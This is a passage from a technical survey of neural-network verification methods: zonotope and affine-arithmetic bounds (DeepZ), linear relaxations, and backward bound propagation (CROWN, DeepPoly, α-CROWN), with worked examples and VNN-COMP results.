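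The criterion treats each neuron on its own. Singh and colleagues mention minimising the volume of the whole output zonotope instead, but they judge that this would take too much computation, and the verifier could no longer handle the neurons separately.

### Sigmoid and tanh

Some networks use the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), or tanh in place of ReLU. Both are S-shaped, steepest at 0 and flatter the further x is from it. For these functions, DeepZ adds a condition that it does not impose on ReLU: the output range must be exactly [f(l), f(u)]. Among the bands that satisfy it, the area is

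(f(u) − f(l) − λ(u − l))(u − l),

which falls as λ rises. So DeepZ takes the largest slope that is still sound, the smaller of f′(l) and f′(u).

This is the min-range approximation. The smallest slope of an S-shaped function over a range is always at one of the two ends. DeepZ's offset is the same as Rump and Kashiwagi's, and its error is too, once a missing pair of brackets is restored. Rump and Kashiwagi prove their formula for any differentiable function with a smallest slope on the range, and apply it to tanh on ranges that contain 0. They do not list sigmoid, but it is a shifted and rescaled tanh.

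Because of the missing brackets, the printed formula can give an unsound error bound. For sigmoid on [−2, 2], it gives a magnitude of 0.099, but the correct error is 0.171. The paper's definition of "S-shaped" also has a reversed inequality, so it fits functions like sinh, which are flattest in the middle. The endpoint rule would be unsound for those functions, whereas Rump and Kashiwagi's rule uses the smallest slope wherever it occurs. The missing brackets and reversed inequality both look like misprints, since the derivation is right for sigmoid and tanh.

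DeepZ thus uses the Chebyshev line for ReLU and the min-range line for the smooth functions, though the paper presents all of them as optimal in area. For sigmoid and tanh, that is true only among bands that keep the function's exact output range. On [−2, 2], the min-range line for tanh has a slope of 0.071 and an error of 0.823, so it loses nearly all dependence on the input. A line along the chord, which Rump and Kashiwagi use for their Chebyshev mode, has a slope of 0.482 and an error of 0.283. Its band has about a third of the area, but its output range is [−1.247, 1.247], which extends well beyond the values tanh can take. The DeepZ paper doesn't compare the two lines, so it leaves unclear which would let a verifier prove more about a tanh network.

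### What DeepZ replaced

Gehr, Mirman and others had brought zonotopes into network verification slightly earlier the same year with AI2. AI2 treats a ReLU like a program with two branches. For each neuron in turn, it cuts the zonotope at z = 0, sets z to 0 throughout the negative part, and then encloses both parts in a single zonotope.

Cutting and joining generally don't yield zonotopes, so both steps have to enlarge the set. For example, cutting the small network's diamond at z₁ = 0 leaves a triangle with corners (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). A triangle has no centre of symmetry, so it is not a zonotope, and AI2 would have to enclose it in a larger set before the join. Singh and colleagues say that the join takes a lot of computation and gives an imprecise approximation. DeepZ's rule never cuts the zonotope. It changes only one affine form and takes time proportional to the number of noise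 symbols.

Singh and colleagues compared the verifiers on a fully connected network with 610 hidden neurons that classifies handwritten digits. For each of the first 100 test images, they tried to prove that the classification stays the same when every pixel may change by up to ε, for values of ε from 0.005 to 0.03. AI2 proved significantly fewer of these properties than DeepZ and took longer. Fast-Lin, which bounds ReLUs with pairs of lines, proved as many as DeepZ, but DeepZ was up to 2.5 times faster.

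DeepZ also scaled to much larger networks. With ε = 0.1, it proved 97% of the properties of a digit classifier with 88,500 hidden neurons, taking an average of 133 seconds per image. That network was trained with DiffAI, a method that makes networks easier to verify, so the result reflects the training as much as the bound. Even with such training, the share of properties proved fell quickly as ε grew. On a network with 34,688 hidden neurons, it fell from 97% at ε = 0.1 to 79% at 0.2 and 37% at 0.3. For a classifier of small colour photographs with 62,464 hidden neurons, DeepZ proved 50% of the properties at ε = 0.006.

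### The same band from linear programming

DeepZ and Fast-Lin tied because both use the same band. An earlier method from optimisation uses it too.

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, start from the tightest convex set around an unstable ReLU. This is the triangle with the corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), and three inequalities describe it:

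ReLU(z) ≥ 0, ReLU(z) ≥ z, and ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The triangle's area is −ul/2, half that of the DeepZ parallelogram. With a triangle for every unstable neuron, finding the worst output becomes a *linear program*, which minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Standard solvers can handle such programs, but Wong and Kolter considered solving one for every image and every competing class intractable.

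Wong and Kolter turn instead to the *dual* problem, where any permitted solution, not just the best one, gives a sound bound on the original problem. In the dual, each unstable neuron has a free parameter α between 0 and 1, which is the slope of a lower line αz that passes below the triangle. They set α = u/(u − l) for every neuron, which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. A single backward pass through a slightly modified network then yields the bound. This takes little enough computation that they could run it during training, and they obtained a digit classifier whose test error is provably below 5.8% under any change of up to 0.1 per pixel.

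Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, introduced Fast-Lin without any linear program. They simply bound each unstable ReLU by two parallel lines,

uz/(u − l) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

and carry these bounds through the layers. The midline between the two is pz − pl/2, and −pl/2 equals −ul/(2(u − l)), so this is again the Chebyshev line with the Chebyshev error on either side. Weng and colleagues noticed the match with Wong and Kolter and wrote that the two frameworks "coincidentally produce the same procedure" for the bounds of each layer.

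These works give different reasons for choosing the same slope. Stolfi and de Figueiredo minimise the greatest error, and DeepZ minimises an area. Wong and Kolter wanted a linear backward pass, and Weng and colleagues wanted to save computation, since parallel lines let the upper and lower bounds share most of their terms. The works agree partly because the upper edge of the triangle is fixed, so only one band combines the tightest upper line with a lower line parallel to it.

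How much does the band give away compared with the triangle? Weng and colleagues measured the largest ε for which each method could prove that an image keeps its class, averaged over 100 images. For the smallest networks they could also compute the true value with Reluplex, an exact but very slow solver:

| Layers × neurons | Fast-Lin | Linear programming | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 20 | 0.0309 | 0.0319 | 0.0777 |
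| 3 × 20 | 0.0229 | 0.0246 | 0.0682 |
| 2 × 1024 | 0.0308 | 0.0339 | not feasible |
| 3 × 1024 | 0.0222 | 0.0243 | not feasible |

The band reduces the provable ε by 3% to 9%, but Fast-Lin needed only 0.16 seconds per image on the network with two layers of 1,024 neurons, where linear programming took 20.8 seconds. Relaxing each ReLU separately reduces the provable ε more. Linear programming does this too, and on the small networks the ε it proves is less than half of the true value.

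### Why the boxes are equal

DeepZ and Wong and Kolter's method use the same band for a ReLU, but DeepZ carries a set forward through the layers, whereas Wong and Kolter compute each bound by a backward pass. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues, 2022) proves that, at every layer of a deep network, the smallest box around the DeepZ zonotope is exactly the box of Wong–Kolter bounds.

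Their geometric proof treats each ReLU as adding a new coordinate, its output, to the set of possible values. With α = u/(u − l), Wong and Kolter in effect confine this coordinate to the same parallelogram over z as DeepZ does. DeepZ then drops the old coordinates, but this does not change the ranges of those that remain.

One can also check the equality by writing out both upper bounds for a neuron in some later layer. Replace every earlier ReLU by its slope: 1 if the neuron is always active, 0 if it is never active, and pⱼ for an unstable neuron j. The neuron in question then depends linearly on the inputs, with some value c at the centre of the input box and some half-width r due to the inputs. Let aⱼ be the total weight with which the output of the unstable neuron j reaches it. In DeepZ, neuron j contributes an offset Δⱼ and an error Δⱼ, so the upper bound is

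c + r + Σ(aⱼΔⱼ + |aⱼ|Δⱼ).

Wong and Kolter's upper bound is

c + r + Σ(−pⱼlⱼ) max(0, aⱼ).

Since aⱼ + |aⱼ| = 2 max(0, aⱼ) and 2Δⱼ = −pⱼlⱼ, the sums agree term by term. The lower bounds agree in the same way. Both methods have exact ranges in the first layer. If they agree on l and u up to some layer, they use the same slopes and errors there, so they also agree on the next layer.

The offset is essential to this argument, but the formula Jordan and colleagues print for the new zonotope omits it from the centre. For z in [−2, 2], a band without the offset would give ReLU(z) the range [−1.5, 1.5], which excludes ReLU(2) = 2.

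The proposition covers only boxes, and a zonotope is generally smaller than the box around it. This does not matter for the usual verification task, which is to prove that one class scores higher than another. A verifier can subtract the two scores in an extra linear layer, and the equality then also holds for the bounds on their difference. Apart from rounding, DeepZ, Fast-Lin and the Wong–Kolter bound therefore prove the same properties of this kind.

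The zonotope's shape matters if a later calculation uses it in a nonlinear way. Jordan and colleagues replaced boxes with zonotopes in a slower optimisation method that tightens its bounds over many steps. On a convolutional digit classifier with ε = 0.12, their method verified 52.6% of the images in 38 seconds each, compared with 16.6% in 6 seconds each for an established method that uses boxes. The two methods differ in more than the sets they use, so the zonotopes may not account for all of the gain.

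### The small network again

In the small network, z₁ = ε₁ + ε₂ and z₂ = ε₁ − ε₂ both lie in [−2, 2]. The slope is therefore 2/4 = 1/2, and the offset and the error are 4/8 = 1/2:

ReLU(z₁) = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₃
ReLU(z₂) = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₄

The sum is y = 1 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄, which lies in [−1, 3]. Wong and Kolter's lines give the same interval, because the upper lines add up to x₁ + 2, which is at most 3, and the lower lines add up to x₁, which is at least −1.

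The true range is [0, 2], and interval arithmetic gave [0, 4]. The upper bound is now tighter because ε₂ cancels, which rules out both ReLU outputs being 2 at once. The lower bound is looser because each band extends down to −1 at z = −2, where the true output is 0. Adding the two ranges [−1, 2] while ignoring shared symbols would give [−2, 4], and the cancellation tightens this by one unit at each end, to [−1, 3].

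The upper end stays at 3 because the affine form treats ε₃ and ε₄ as independent. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, the true value of ε₃ is |z₁| − 1 and that of ε₄ is |z₂| − 1. Over the input square, |z₁| + |z₂| is at most 2, so ε₃ + ε₄ is at most 0, but the affine form allows this sum to reach 2. Adding the constraint ε₃ + ε₄ ≤ 0 would lower the upper end to exactly 2.

The affine range [−1, 3] is as wide as the interval range [0, 4], only shifted. If the verifier stores an interval next to each affine form, as Rump and Kashiwagi do, it can intersect the two ranges to get [0, 3]. This proves the bound y ≤ 3, which intervals alone could not. A ReLU applied to y in a further layer would be stable on [0, 3] and therefore exact, but on [−1, 3] it would be unstable and add an error of 3/8.

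Jordan and colleagues use this idea inside the network. Before each ReLU, they intersect the neuron's range with a box from some other method and apply the DeepZ rule to the narrower range. This never enlarges the new error term. However, the resulting zonotope does not always lie strictly inside DeepZ's, as they state it does. Suppose z = 2ε₁, and another method has shown that z is at least −1. On [−1, 2] the slope is 2/3 and the offset and error are 1/3, so the output form is 1/3 + (4/3)ε₁ + (1/3)ε₂, with the range [−4/3, 2]. DeepZ's own range is [−1, 2]. The new lower bound is looser because the steeper line is lower at z = −2, a value that the form still allows. The result is sound, but intersecting again after the ReLU is worthwhile. With boxes from plain interval arithmetic, Jordan and colleagues found the improvement over DeepZ very minor, as one would expect in deeper layers, where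 those boxes are much wider than the zonotope.

The DeepZ rule is still in use. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) builds on it to compare a network's behaviour on pairs of inputs. The paper's example uses this same network, but with inputs in [0, 1], so z₁ lies in [0, 2] and is stable, and only z₂, which lies in [−1, 1], needs a band. The example sets the band's offset and error to 0.5 each, but the rule gives 0.25 for both. The resulting bound of [0, 3] is sound but no tighter than the one from interval arithmetic. The correct values give [0, 2.5].

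Least area for each neuron does not imply the best bound on the output. If both ReLUs of the small network, with inputs in [−1, 1] again, use a band of slope λ, the output bounds are:

| Slope λ | Bound on y |
|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 4] |
| 1/4 | [−0.5, 3.5] |
| 1/2 | [−1, 3] |
| 3/4 | [−1.5, 4.5] |
| 1 | [−2, 6] |

The best slope is 1/2 (the least-area choice) for the upper end and 0 for the lower end. An affine form has to use one slope for both edges of its band, but a method that stores the lower and upper lines separately can use a different slope for each.

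## Separate lower and upper lines, and working backward from the output

A verifier can escape the single slope of an affine form by giving each neuron two lines. If a neuron's input z lies in [l, u] and σ is the function it applies, a *linear relaxation* is a pair of linear functions with

λz + μ ≤ σ(z) ≤ κz + ν for every z in [l, u],

where the slopes λ and κ may differ. For an unstable ReLU, the upper line is the chord u(z − l)/(u − l), as before, and the lower line is αz with any slope α from 0 to 1.

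Zonotopes do not allow this freedom, because every zonotope has a centre of symmetry. With z in [−2, 2] and α = 0, the region between the lines is the triangle with corners (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 2), which has none. A verifier with two lines per neuron therefore needs something other than shared noise symbols to track how neurons depend on each other.

### Two equations per neuron, pushed forward

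Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) introduced the verifier ReluVal in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*. For each neuron, ReluVal stores a lower and an upper bound, each a linear equation in the network's inputs. Together the two equations form a *symbolic interval*. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes them as stored in two matrices per layer, one for the coefficients of the lower equations and one for those of the upper equations.

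A linear layer combines these equations in the same way as interval bound propagation combines numbers:

Eq_up = W⁺Eq_up,prev + W⁻Eq_low,prev + b,

and the lower equation follows by exchanging "up" and "low" on the right.

ReluVal's introductory example is a toy network that steers an aircraft. Its inputs are an intruder's distance s, in [4, 6], and angle of approach t, in [1, 5]. Two neurons compute 2s + 3t and s + t, and the output is the first minus the second, which must stay below 20. Interval arithmetic gives [11, 27] − [5, 11] = [0, 22], which is too loose to prove that the output stays below 20. Both neurons are always positive, so their ReLUs change nothing, and subtracting their expressions gives s + 2t, which lies in [6, 16].

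At an unstable ReLU, ReluVal replaces the lower equation with the constant 0. It also replaces the upper equation with a constant, the equation's largest value, unless the equation is positive over the whole input box, in which case it stays. In the small network from the previous sections, both first-layer ReLUs are unstable, so their outputs become [0, 2] and the bound on y is [0, 4], the same as with intervals. ReluVal still reduced the error of the output bounds by 85.67% compared with plain intervals in Wang and colleagues' tests. This is possible because, for most networks and input ranges, only a small proportion of the ReLUs are unstable.

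The same group's next verifier, Neurify, keeps a sloping line at unstable neurons too. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, replace the two equations by

lower: u_low/(u_low − l_low) · Eq_low
upper: u_up/(u_up − l_up) · (Eq_up − l_up),

where [l_low, u_low] is the range of the lower equation over the input box and [l_up, u_up] that of the upper one. In the first layer with unstable neurons, the two equations are still identical, so the lines are parallel and form the band that DeepZ uses. For the small network, this gives x₁ ≤ y ≤ x₁ + 2 and hence [−1, 3].

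In deeper layers, the lower and upper equations can have different slopes. Suppose the small network also computes d = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) and applies another ReLU to it. Neurify's lower equation for d is x₂ − 1, which lies in [−2, 0], and its upper equation is x₂ + 1, which lies in [0, 2]. The lower equation is never positive, so the lower bound on ReLU(d) is 0. The upper equation is never negative, so it passes through the ReLU unchanged. A rule that used only the overall range [−2, 2] for both equations would draw the chord and return x₂/2 + 3/2 as the upper equation. At x₂ = −1, this gives an upper bound of 1, whereas Neurify's is 0.

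Wang and colleagues report that this relaxation removed 59.64% more overestimation on average than ReluVal's symbolic intervals. They also prove that each line minimizes the maximum distance from ReLU. Stolfi and de Figueiredo had used the same criterion for affine forms, but here each line must stay on one side of the function. The lower line again has slope u/(u − l).

### Substituting backward

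CROWN and DeepPoly store less per neuron and compute more. For each neuron they keep the two lines in that neuron's own input z, its range [l, u], and the weights that connect z to the previous layer. They keep no equation in the network's inputs. To bound a quantity, they start from it and work toward the inputs, a procedure known as *backward substitution*. For an upper bound, the steps are:

1. Write the quantity as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
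2. Replace each output that has a positive coefficient by its upper line, and each output that has a negative coefficient by its lower line.
3. Replace each z by its weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and collect terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs remain. Then set each input to its upper end if its coefficient is positive and to its lower end if it is negative.

To compute a lower bound, the verifier makes the opposite choice in steps 2 and 4. The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier runs this procedure for every neuron, layer by layer, from the first layer to the output.

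*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which gives each neuron its own pair of lines and includes Fast-Lin, whose two lines are parallel, as a special case. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly. For ReLU networks, CROWN and DeepPoly use the same lines and the same substitution, but the CROWN paper presents the method as a bound on adversarial changes, while the DeepPoly paper presents it as a set of rules for analysing programs.

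In the small network, both coefficients in y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) are positive. The upper bound uses both chords, z/2 + 1, which add up to x₁ + 2, at most 3. The lower bound uses both lower lines, which add up to α(z₁ + z₂) = 2αx₁:

| Lower slope α | Lower function | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | [0, 3] |
| 1/2 | x₁ | [−1, 3] |
| 1 | 2x₁ | [−2, 3] |

A slope of 1/2 gives the same result as affine arithmetic. With a slope of 0, backward substitution gives [0, 3] directly, whereas affine arithmetic had to intersect its range with the range from a separate interval computation.

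In d = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), the two ReLU terms have opposite signs, so the upper bound uses the upper line for ReLU(z₁) and the lower line for ReLU(z₂). With α = 0, this gives d ≤ z₁/2 + 1 ≤ 2, and 2 is the true maximum of d.

### What backward substitution gains and what it costs

Backward substitution can give a tighter bound than pushing equations forward, as Neurify does, even with the same lines. Suppose a later layer adds y and d. The sum is 2ReLU(z₁), because ReLU(z₂) cancels, and its true maximum is 4. Neurify's upper equations are x₁ + 2 for y and x₂ + 1 for d, and their sum can reach 5. The equation for y contains the upper line of ReLU(z₂) and the one for d contains minus its lower line, so the gap between the lines remains after the addition. Backward substitution adds the coefficients of ReLU(z₂) before choosing a line. They sum to 0, so it needs no line for that neuron, and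 the bound is 4.

Affine arithmetic also gives 4 here, because the error of ReLU(z₂) has its own noise symbol, which cancels. Neurify's equations contain only the inputs as unknowns, so intermediate errors cannot cancel later. This makes them closer to Hansen's generalized interval arithmetic, which has the same limitation.

Backward substitution takes more computing time. ReluVal's main test case was ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions with 5 inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Pushing both equations forward into the sixth layer takes 50 × 50 × 5 × 2 = 25,000 multiplications, leaving aside the constant terms. Backward substitution from the sixth layer takes about a million, 41 times as many, because it passes through the full width of the layers before it for each neuron and each of the two bounds.

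In general, for L layers of n neurons and n₀ inputs, the forward method takes on the order of Ln²n₀ multiplications and the backward method L²n³. The forward method's advantage shrinks as the number of inputs grows. The ReluVal paper also reports tests on a digit classifier with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 512 neurons. For the second hidden layer, both methods take the same number of multiplications.

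Zonotopes also take on the order of L²n³ multiplications in the worst case, when every neuron is unstable. Each layer then adds n noise symbols, and all of them are carried to the output. But a finished zonotope gives the range of any further linear function of the outputs with little extra computation, while backward substitution needs a new pass for each function. Once the ranges of all hidden neurons are known, one such pass takes about as many multiplications as one evaluation of the network.

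### Choosing the lower slope

Before the verifier has looked at the output, it has to choose α from l and u alone. The area between the chord and the lower line αz is

(u − l)(u − α(u + l))/2.

This is linear in α, so its minimum is always at 0 or 1. CROWN's adaptive version and DeepPoly both choose the minimizing slope, which is 1 if u is greater than −l and 0 if it is smaller. A mostly active neuron is therefore bounded below by z, and a mostly inactive one by 0.

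On [−2, 2], every α gives an area of 4, so the rule does not determine a slope. Yet the lower bound on y ranges from 0 to −2 depending on the slope. Neurify's criterion, which minimizes the largest error, selects α = 1/2 and gives a bound of −1. Neither criterion accounts for the weights through which a neuron's output affects the quantity being bounded, so neither singles out α = 0, the best choice here.

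*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats each slope α as a parameter to optimise, a method now called α-CROWN. The lower bound on the output is a function of all the slopes, so a program can compute its gradient as it would when training a network. The program repeatedly adjusts the slopes to raise the bound, resetting any slope outside [0, 1] to the nearest endpoint. It can stop after any step, because every choice of slopes between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound.

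With separate slopes for the two ReLUs in the small network, the lower function is (α₁ + α₂)x₁ + (α₁ − α₂)x₂, and the bound is

−|α₁ + α₂| − |α₁ − α₂|.

At α₁ = α₂ = 1/2 this bound equals −1, and lowering both slopes by the same amount raises it. Lowering each slope by 1/4 twice gives α₁ = α₂ = 0 and a bound of 0, which is the true minimum.

Further optimisation cannot lower the upper bound from 3, because both ReLUs enter it through their chords, which have no free parameters. Linear programming with the full triangle for each neuron also gives 3. Lowering the bound to the true value of 2 would require a constraint that links the two neurons, or splitting the problem into cases.

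In a deeper network, optimisation can also improve upper bounds, because negative weights make these bounds depend on lower lines, and the slopes in earlier layers affect the ranges used to draw later chords. According to a description reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, the current implementation optimises the bounds of hidden and final layers jointly.

Smooth activation functions allow more choice in both lines. Zhang and colleagues cover tanh, sigmoid and arctan as well as ReLU, and note that their framework can also use quadratic bounds. When the input interval of tanh contains both negative and positive values, CROWN draws the upper line from the curve's left end to a point where it touches the curve, and the lower line in the same way from the right end. On [−2, 2], the lines are y = 0.582x ± 0.199.

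This band is tighter than the one from either mode of affine arithmetic. DeepPoly uses the min-range slope on such ranges, which here makes its band about four times as wide as CROWN's. So the two verifiers produce the same band for ReLU but can produce considerably different ones for tanh.

### From layers to computation graphs

Many networks are not simple chains of layers. In a *residual* network, for example, a later layer also receives the values from before a ReLU. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) extended backward substitution to such networks in a software library, auto_LiRPA. The library represents a network as a graph whose nodes are operations, and each type of operation needs only a rule for its lower and upper linear bounds.

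The program visits the nodes in reverse order, from the output to the inputs. When several later operations use the same value, the program adds up the coefficients from all of them before moving on to whatever that value depends on. For example, v = 2ReLU(z) − z, which equals |z|, uses z twice. For the lower bound, the path through the ReLU contributes 2αz and the direct path contributes −z, so the coefficient of z is 2α − 1. Reverse-mode automatic differentiation, the standard way to compute a network's gradient, works in the same order.

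According to the description in Ladner and colleagues, the library now handles convolutions, pooling, recurrent networks and transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Transformers multiply uncertain quantities by each other, so they need linear bounds for a product. For x in [x_lo, x_hi] and y in [y_lo, y_hi], *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses

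xy ≥ y_lo·x + x_lo·y − x_lo·y_lo
xy ≤ y_hi·x + x_lo·y − x_lo·y_hi.

The lower bound holds because (x − x_lo)(y − y_lo) is never negative, and the upper bound holds because (x − x_lo)(y − y_hi) is never positive. An affine product, by contrast, has a single linear part with an error on both sides.

### When a zonotope is tighter

Neither method is better in general if the verifier fixes its slopes in advance. For z in [−2, 2], each method allows values of ReLU(z) that the other excludes. DeepZ allows [−1, 0] at z = −2 and [1, 2] at z = 2, while the lines with α = 0 allow only 0 at z = −2 but all of [0, 2] at z = 2.

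The region with α = 0 gives the better lower bound in the small network, but the zonotope gives the better one for v = 2ReLU(z) − z. With z = 2ε₁, the affine form of the ReLU is 0.5 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₂, so v = 1 + ε₂, which lies in [0, 2]. This range is exact, since v = |z|. Backward substitution gives the lower function (2α − 1)z, whose minimum is −2 for both α = 0 and α = 1, and 0 only for α = 1/2.

The area rule can also select the slope that gives the looser bound. If we add 0.5 to the input of each neuron in the small network, the inputs lie in [−1.5, 2.5] and the rule selects slope 1. The lower bound on y is then −1, compared with −0.625 for the zonotope and 0 for slope 0.

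Optimising the slopes removes most of this ambiguity. For given ranges l and u, the zonotope's slope u/(u − l) is one of the permitted values of α, so the best backward bound on any single linear function of the outputs is at least as tight as the zonotope's. Jordan and colleagues showed that the zonotope still has an advantage over a box of bounds when a later calculation uses the joint set of values.

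### Older methods with two bounds

Separate lower and upper bounds are much older than neural network verification. *Computability of Global Solutions to Factorable Nonconvex Programs* (McCormick, 1976) considers functions built from sums, products and functions of one variable. For every intermediate quantity, it constructs a convex function of the inputs that lies below the quantity and a concave function that lies above it. The two product bounds used in verifying transformers are among the paper's four planes for xy.

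Applied to a ReLU whose input z lies between a convex function c and a concave function C, the rules give

max(0, c) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(C − l)/(u − l).

The upper part is a chord applied to an upper bound, as in Neurify. The lower part keeps the kink, so it is tighter than any single line. For the small network, the lower function is max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂), which is the output, and the upper function is x₁ + 2. The bound is therefore [0, 3], as tight as α-CROWN's.

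McCormick's relaxations do less well in deeper layers because, in their basic form, they take l and u from interval arithmetic. The chords in the next layer would therefore span [0, 4], where CROWN uses [0, 3]. Minimising a convex function with kinks also takes more work than minimising a linear function over a box.

Mitsos, Chachuat and Barton (2009), in *McCormick-Based Relaxations of Algorithms*, moved from convex and concave bounds to linear ones. Their method runs forward through a program at one chosen input, computing the convex and concave bounds there and a *subgradient* of each. For a convex function, a subgradient is the slope of a line or plane that touches the function at that point and stays below it everywhere. The values and subgradients together give linear bounds over the whole box. The method carries one slope per input, which suits optimisation problems with few variables.

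The chosen input sets the slopes of the lower lines, as α does. At x₁ = −1, x₂ = 0, both ReLUs of the small network receive −1 and have slope 0, so the lower function is 0. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, both have slope 1 and the lower function is 2x₁, which gives a lower bound of −2. But one point fixes all the neurons' slopes together, while α-CROWN can set each slope independently.

Schweidtmann and Mitsos (2019) applied these relaxations to networks in *Deterministic Global Optimization with Artificial Neural Networks Embedded*. They wanted to optimise engineering systems, such as chemical processes, in which a trained network with tanh neurons replaces part of the model. They derived convex and concave bounds for tanh and passed them forward through the layers.

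The earlier method closest to backward substitution appears in *Interval Analysis on Directed Acyclic Graphs for Global Optimization* (2005), by Schichl and Neumaier; Neumaier had previously criticised affine arithmetic. They represent an optimisation problem as a graph of operations, with a range at each node. They compute these ranges by interval evaluation and narrow them using the problem's constraints. They then derive linear functions that lie below the objective or a constraint. In one method, which they call recursive backward underestimation, a linear bound moves from the result toward the inputs, one operation at a time. This is also the central step of CROWN, published thirteen years later, and of auto_LiRPA.

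Program analysis also used a form of substitution. The analysis in *Symbolic Methods to Enhance the Precision of Numerical Abstract Domains* (Miné, 2006) stores the expression that a program last assigned to each variable. When a later expression uses the variable, the analysis inserts the stored expression and simplifies the result before computing a range. Substitution is exact for the linear parts of a network, as in ReluVal's aircraft example.

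A ReLU, written as a program, is an if-statement that assigns either z or 0. Where the two branches meet, Miné's analysis keeps a stored expression only if it is the same in both, so at an unstable ReLU it uses the interval [0, u]. For the small network, this gives [0, 4], the same bound as ReluVal.

| Method | Bounds on an unstable ReLU | Direction | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCormick (1976) | Kinked convex function below, chord above | Forward | [0, 3] |
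| Mitsos and colleagues (2009) | Slope at a chosen point below, chord above | Forward | [0, 3] to [−2, 3] |
| Miné (2006) | Constants | Substitution, up to the ReLU | [0, 4] |
| ReluVal | Constants, or the upper equation if always positive | Forward | [0, 4] |
| Neurify | Slope u/(u − l) below, chord above | Forward | [−1, 3] |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | Slope 0 or 1 below, chord above | Backward | [0, 3] or [−2, 3] |
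| α-CROWN | Optimised slope below, chord above | Backward | [0, 3] |

So most of the components of symbolic bound propagation existed by 2009. But none of the older methods ran a separate backward pass for every hidden neuron and used the resulting range to draw the lines for the next layer. They also didn't leave one slope per neuron free and adjust all the slopes using gradients. Both steps would have required a lot of computation for a general program, but in a network they consist almost entirely of matrix products, which graphics processors (GPUs) compute quickly.

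### Linear bounds and zonotopes in competition

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, allows a rough comparison of complete tools. Each benchmark is worth 100 points to the best tool on it, so the maximum in the main track was 1,600 in 2025 and 2,400 in 2026. The 2025 figures come from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and the others from Ladner and colleagues:

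| Tool | Bounds it relies on | 2025 score | 2026 score | Properties proved, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Backward linear bounds | 1566.9 (1st) | 2344.0 (1st) | 1,982 |
| Vibecheck | Zonotopes, optimised lines and others | – | 2278.6 (2nd) | 1,947 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes | 1228.4 (3rd) | 1813.6 (3rd) | 1,586 |
| CORA | Zonotopes | 987.2 (4th) | 1055.5 (6th) | 878 |
| SuperSimple | CROWN, then α-CROWN | – | 665.3 (9th) | 544 |

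α,β-CROWN builds on auto_LiRPA and had already won every year from 2021 to 2025, according to Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*. Vibecheck, a newcomer that its developers wrote with the AI coding tool Claude Code in two months, came within 3% of the winner's score. It uses zonotopes and α-CROWN-style slopes side by side.

These scores are a poor measure of the bounds alone, because the leading tools also divide hard problems into cases. SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen entered as a deliberately minimal baseline, doesn't do this and proved about a quarter as many properties as α,β-CROWN, but it also ran without a GPU and took part in fewer benchmarks. CORA took part in only 13 of the 24 benchmarks in 2026. It averaged 81 points on those, compared with PyRAT's 76 and α,β-CROWN's 98 on all 24, but a tool that skips unsuitable benchmarks has an easier set.

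Zonotopes have a practical benefit that the scores do not reflect. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) describes how CORA carries zonotopes through a network using only matrix operations, so a GPU can process many subproblems at once. Because the input and output sets share noise symbols, CORA can also turn a condition on the output into a condition on the inputs.

Suppose we want to prove that y < 2.5 in the small network. The affine form y = 1 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄ can reach 2.5 only if ε₁ is at least 0.5, so any violation must have x₁ in [0.5, 1]. On that smaller box, z₁ and z₂ lie in [−0.5, 2], the chords have slope 0.8, and the upper bound on y falls from 3 to 2.4. This proves the property for all inputs without examining the rest of the range again.

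Backward bounds allow the same step, because they give y ≤ x₁ + 2 and therefore the same condition on x₁. Zhou et al. use linear constraints in this way to shrink the regions that α,β-CROWN has to examine. The α,β-CROWN developers report that this cut the problem size and running time by more than half in one application, to networks that certify the stability of a control system (Kaulen et al.).

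## Rounding errors and the growing number of error terms

The affine bounds so far assume exact arithmetic. A computer stores each number with a fixed number of digits, so nearly every operation on an affine form introduces a small rounding error in each coefficient. Affine arithmetic treats these errors like the error from approximating a nonlinear function, and adds a term with a new noise symbol to cover them. This keeps the result sound, but the forms get longer as the computation proceeds.

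### Why neither rounding direction is safe

Rounding outward keeps an interval sound, but Comba and Stolfi warn that for an affine coefficient "any kind of rounding is wrong". A coefficient describes both how far a quantity can vary and how it moves with other quantities, so enlarging it can make the computed range of a later difference too narrow.

Suppose a program keeps two decimals. Let x̂ = 3 + ε₁, so that x lies in [2, 4], and let u = x/3, whose exact form is 1 + 0.333…ε₁.

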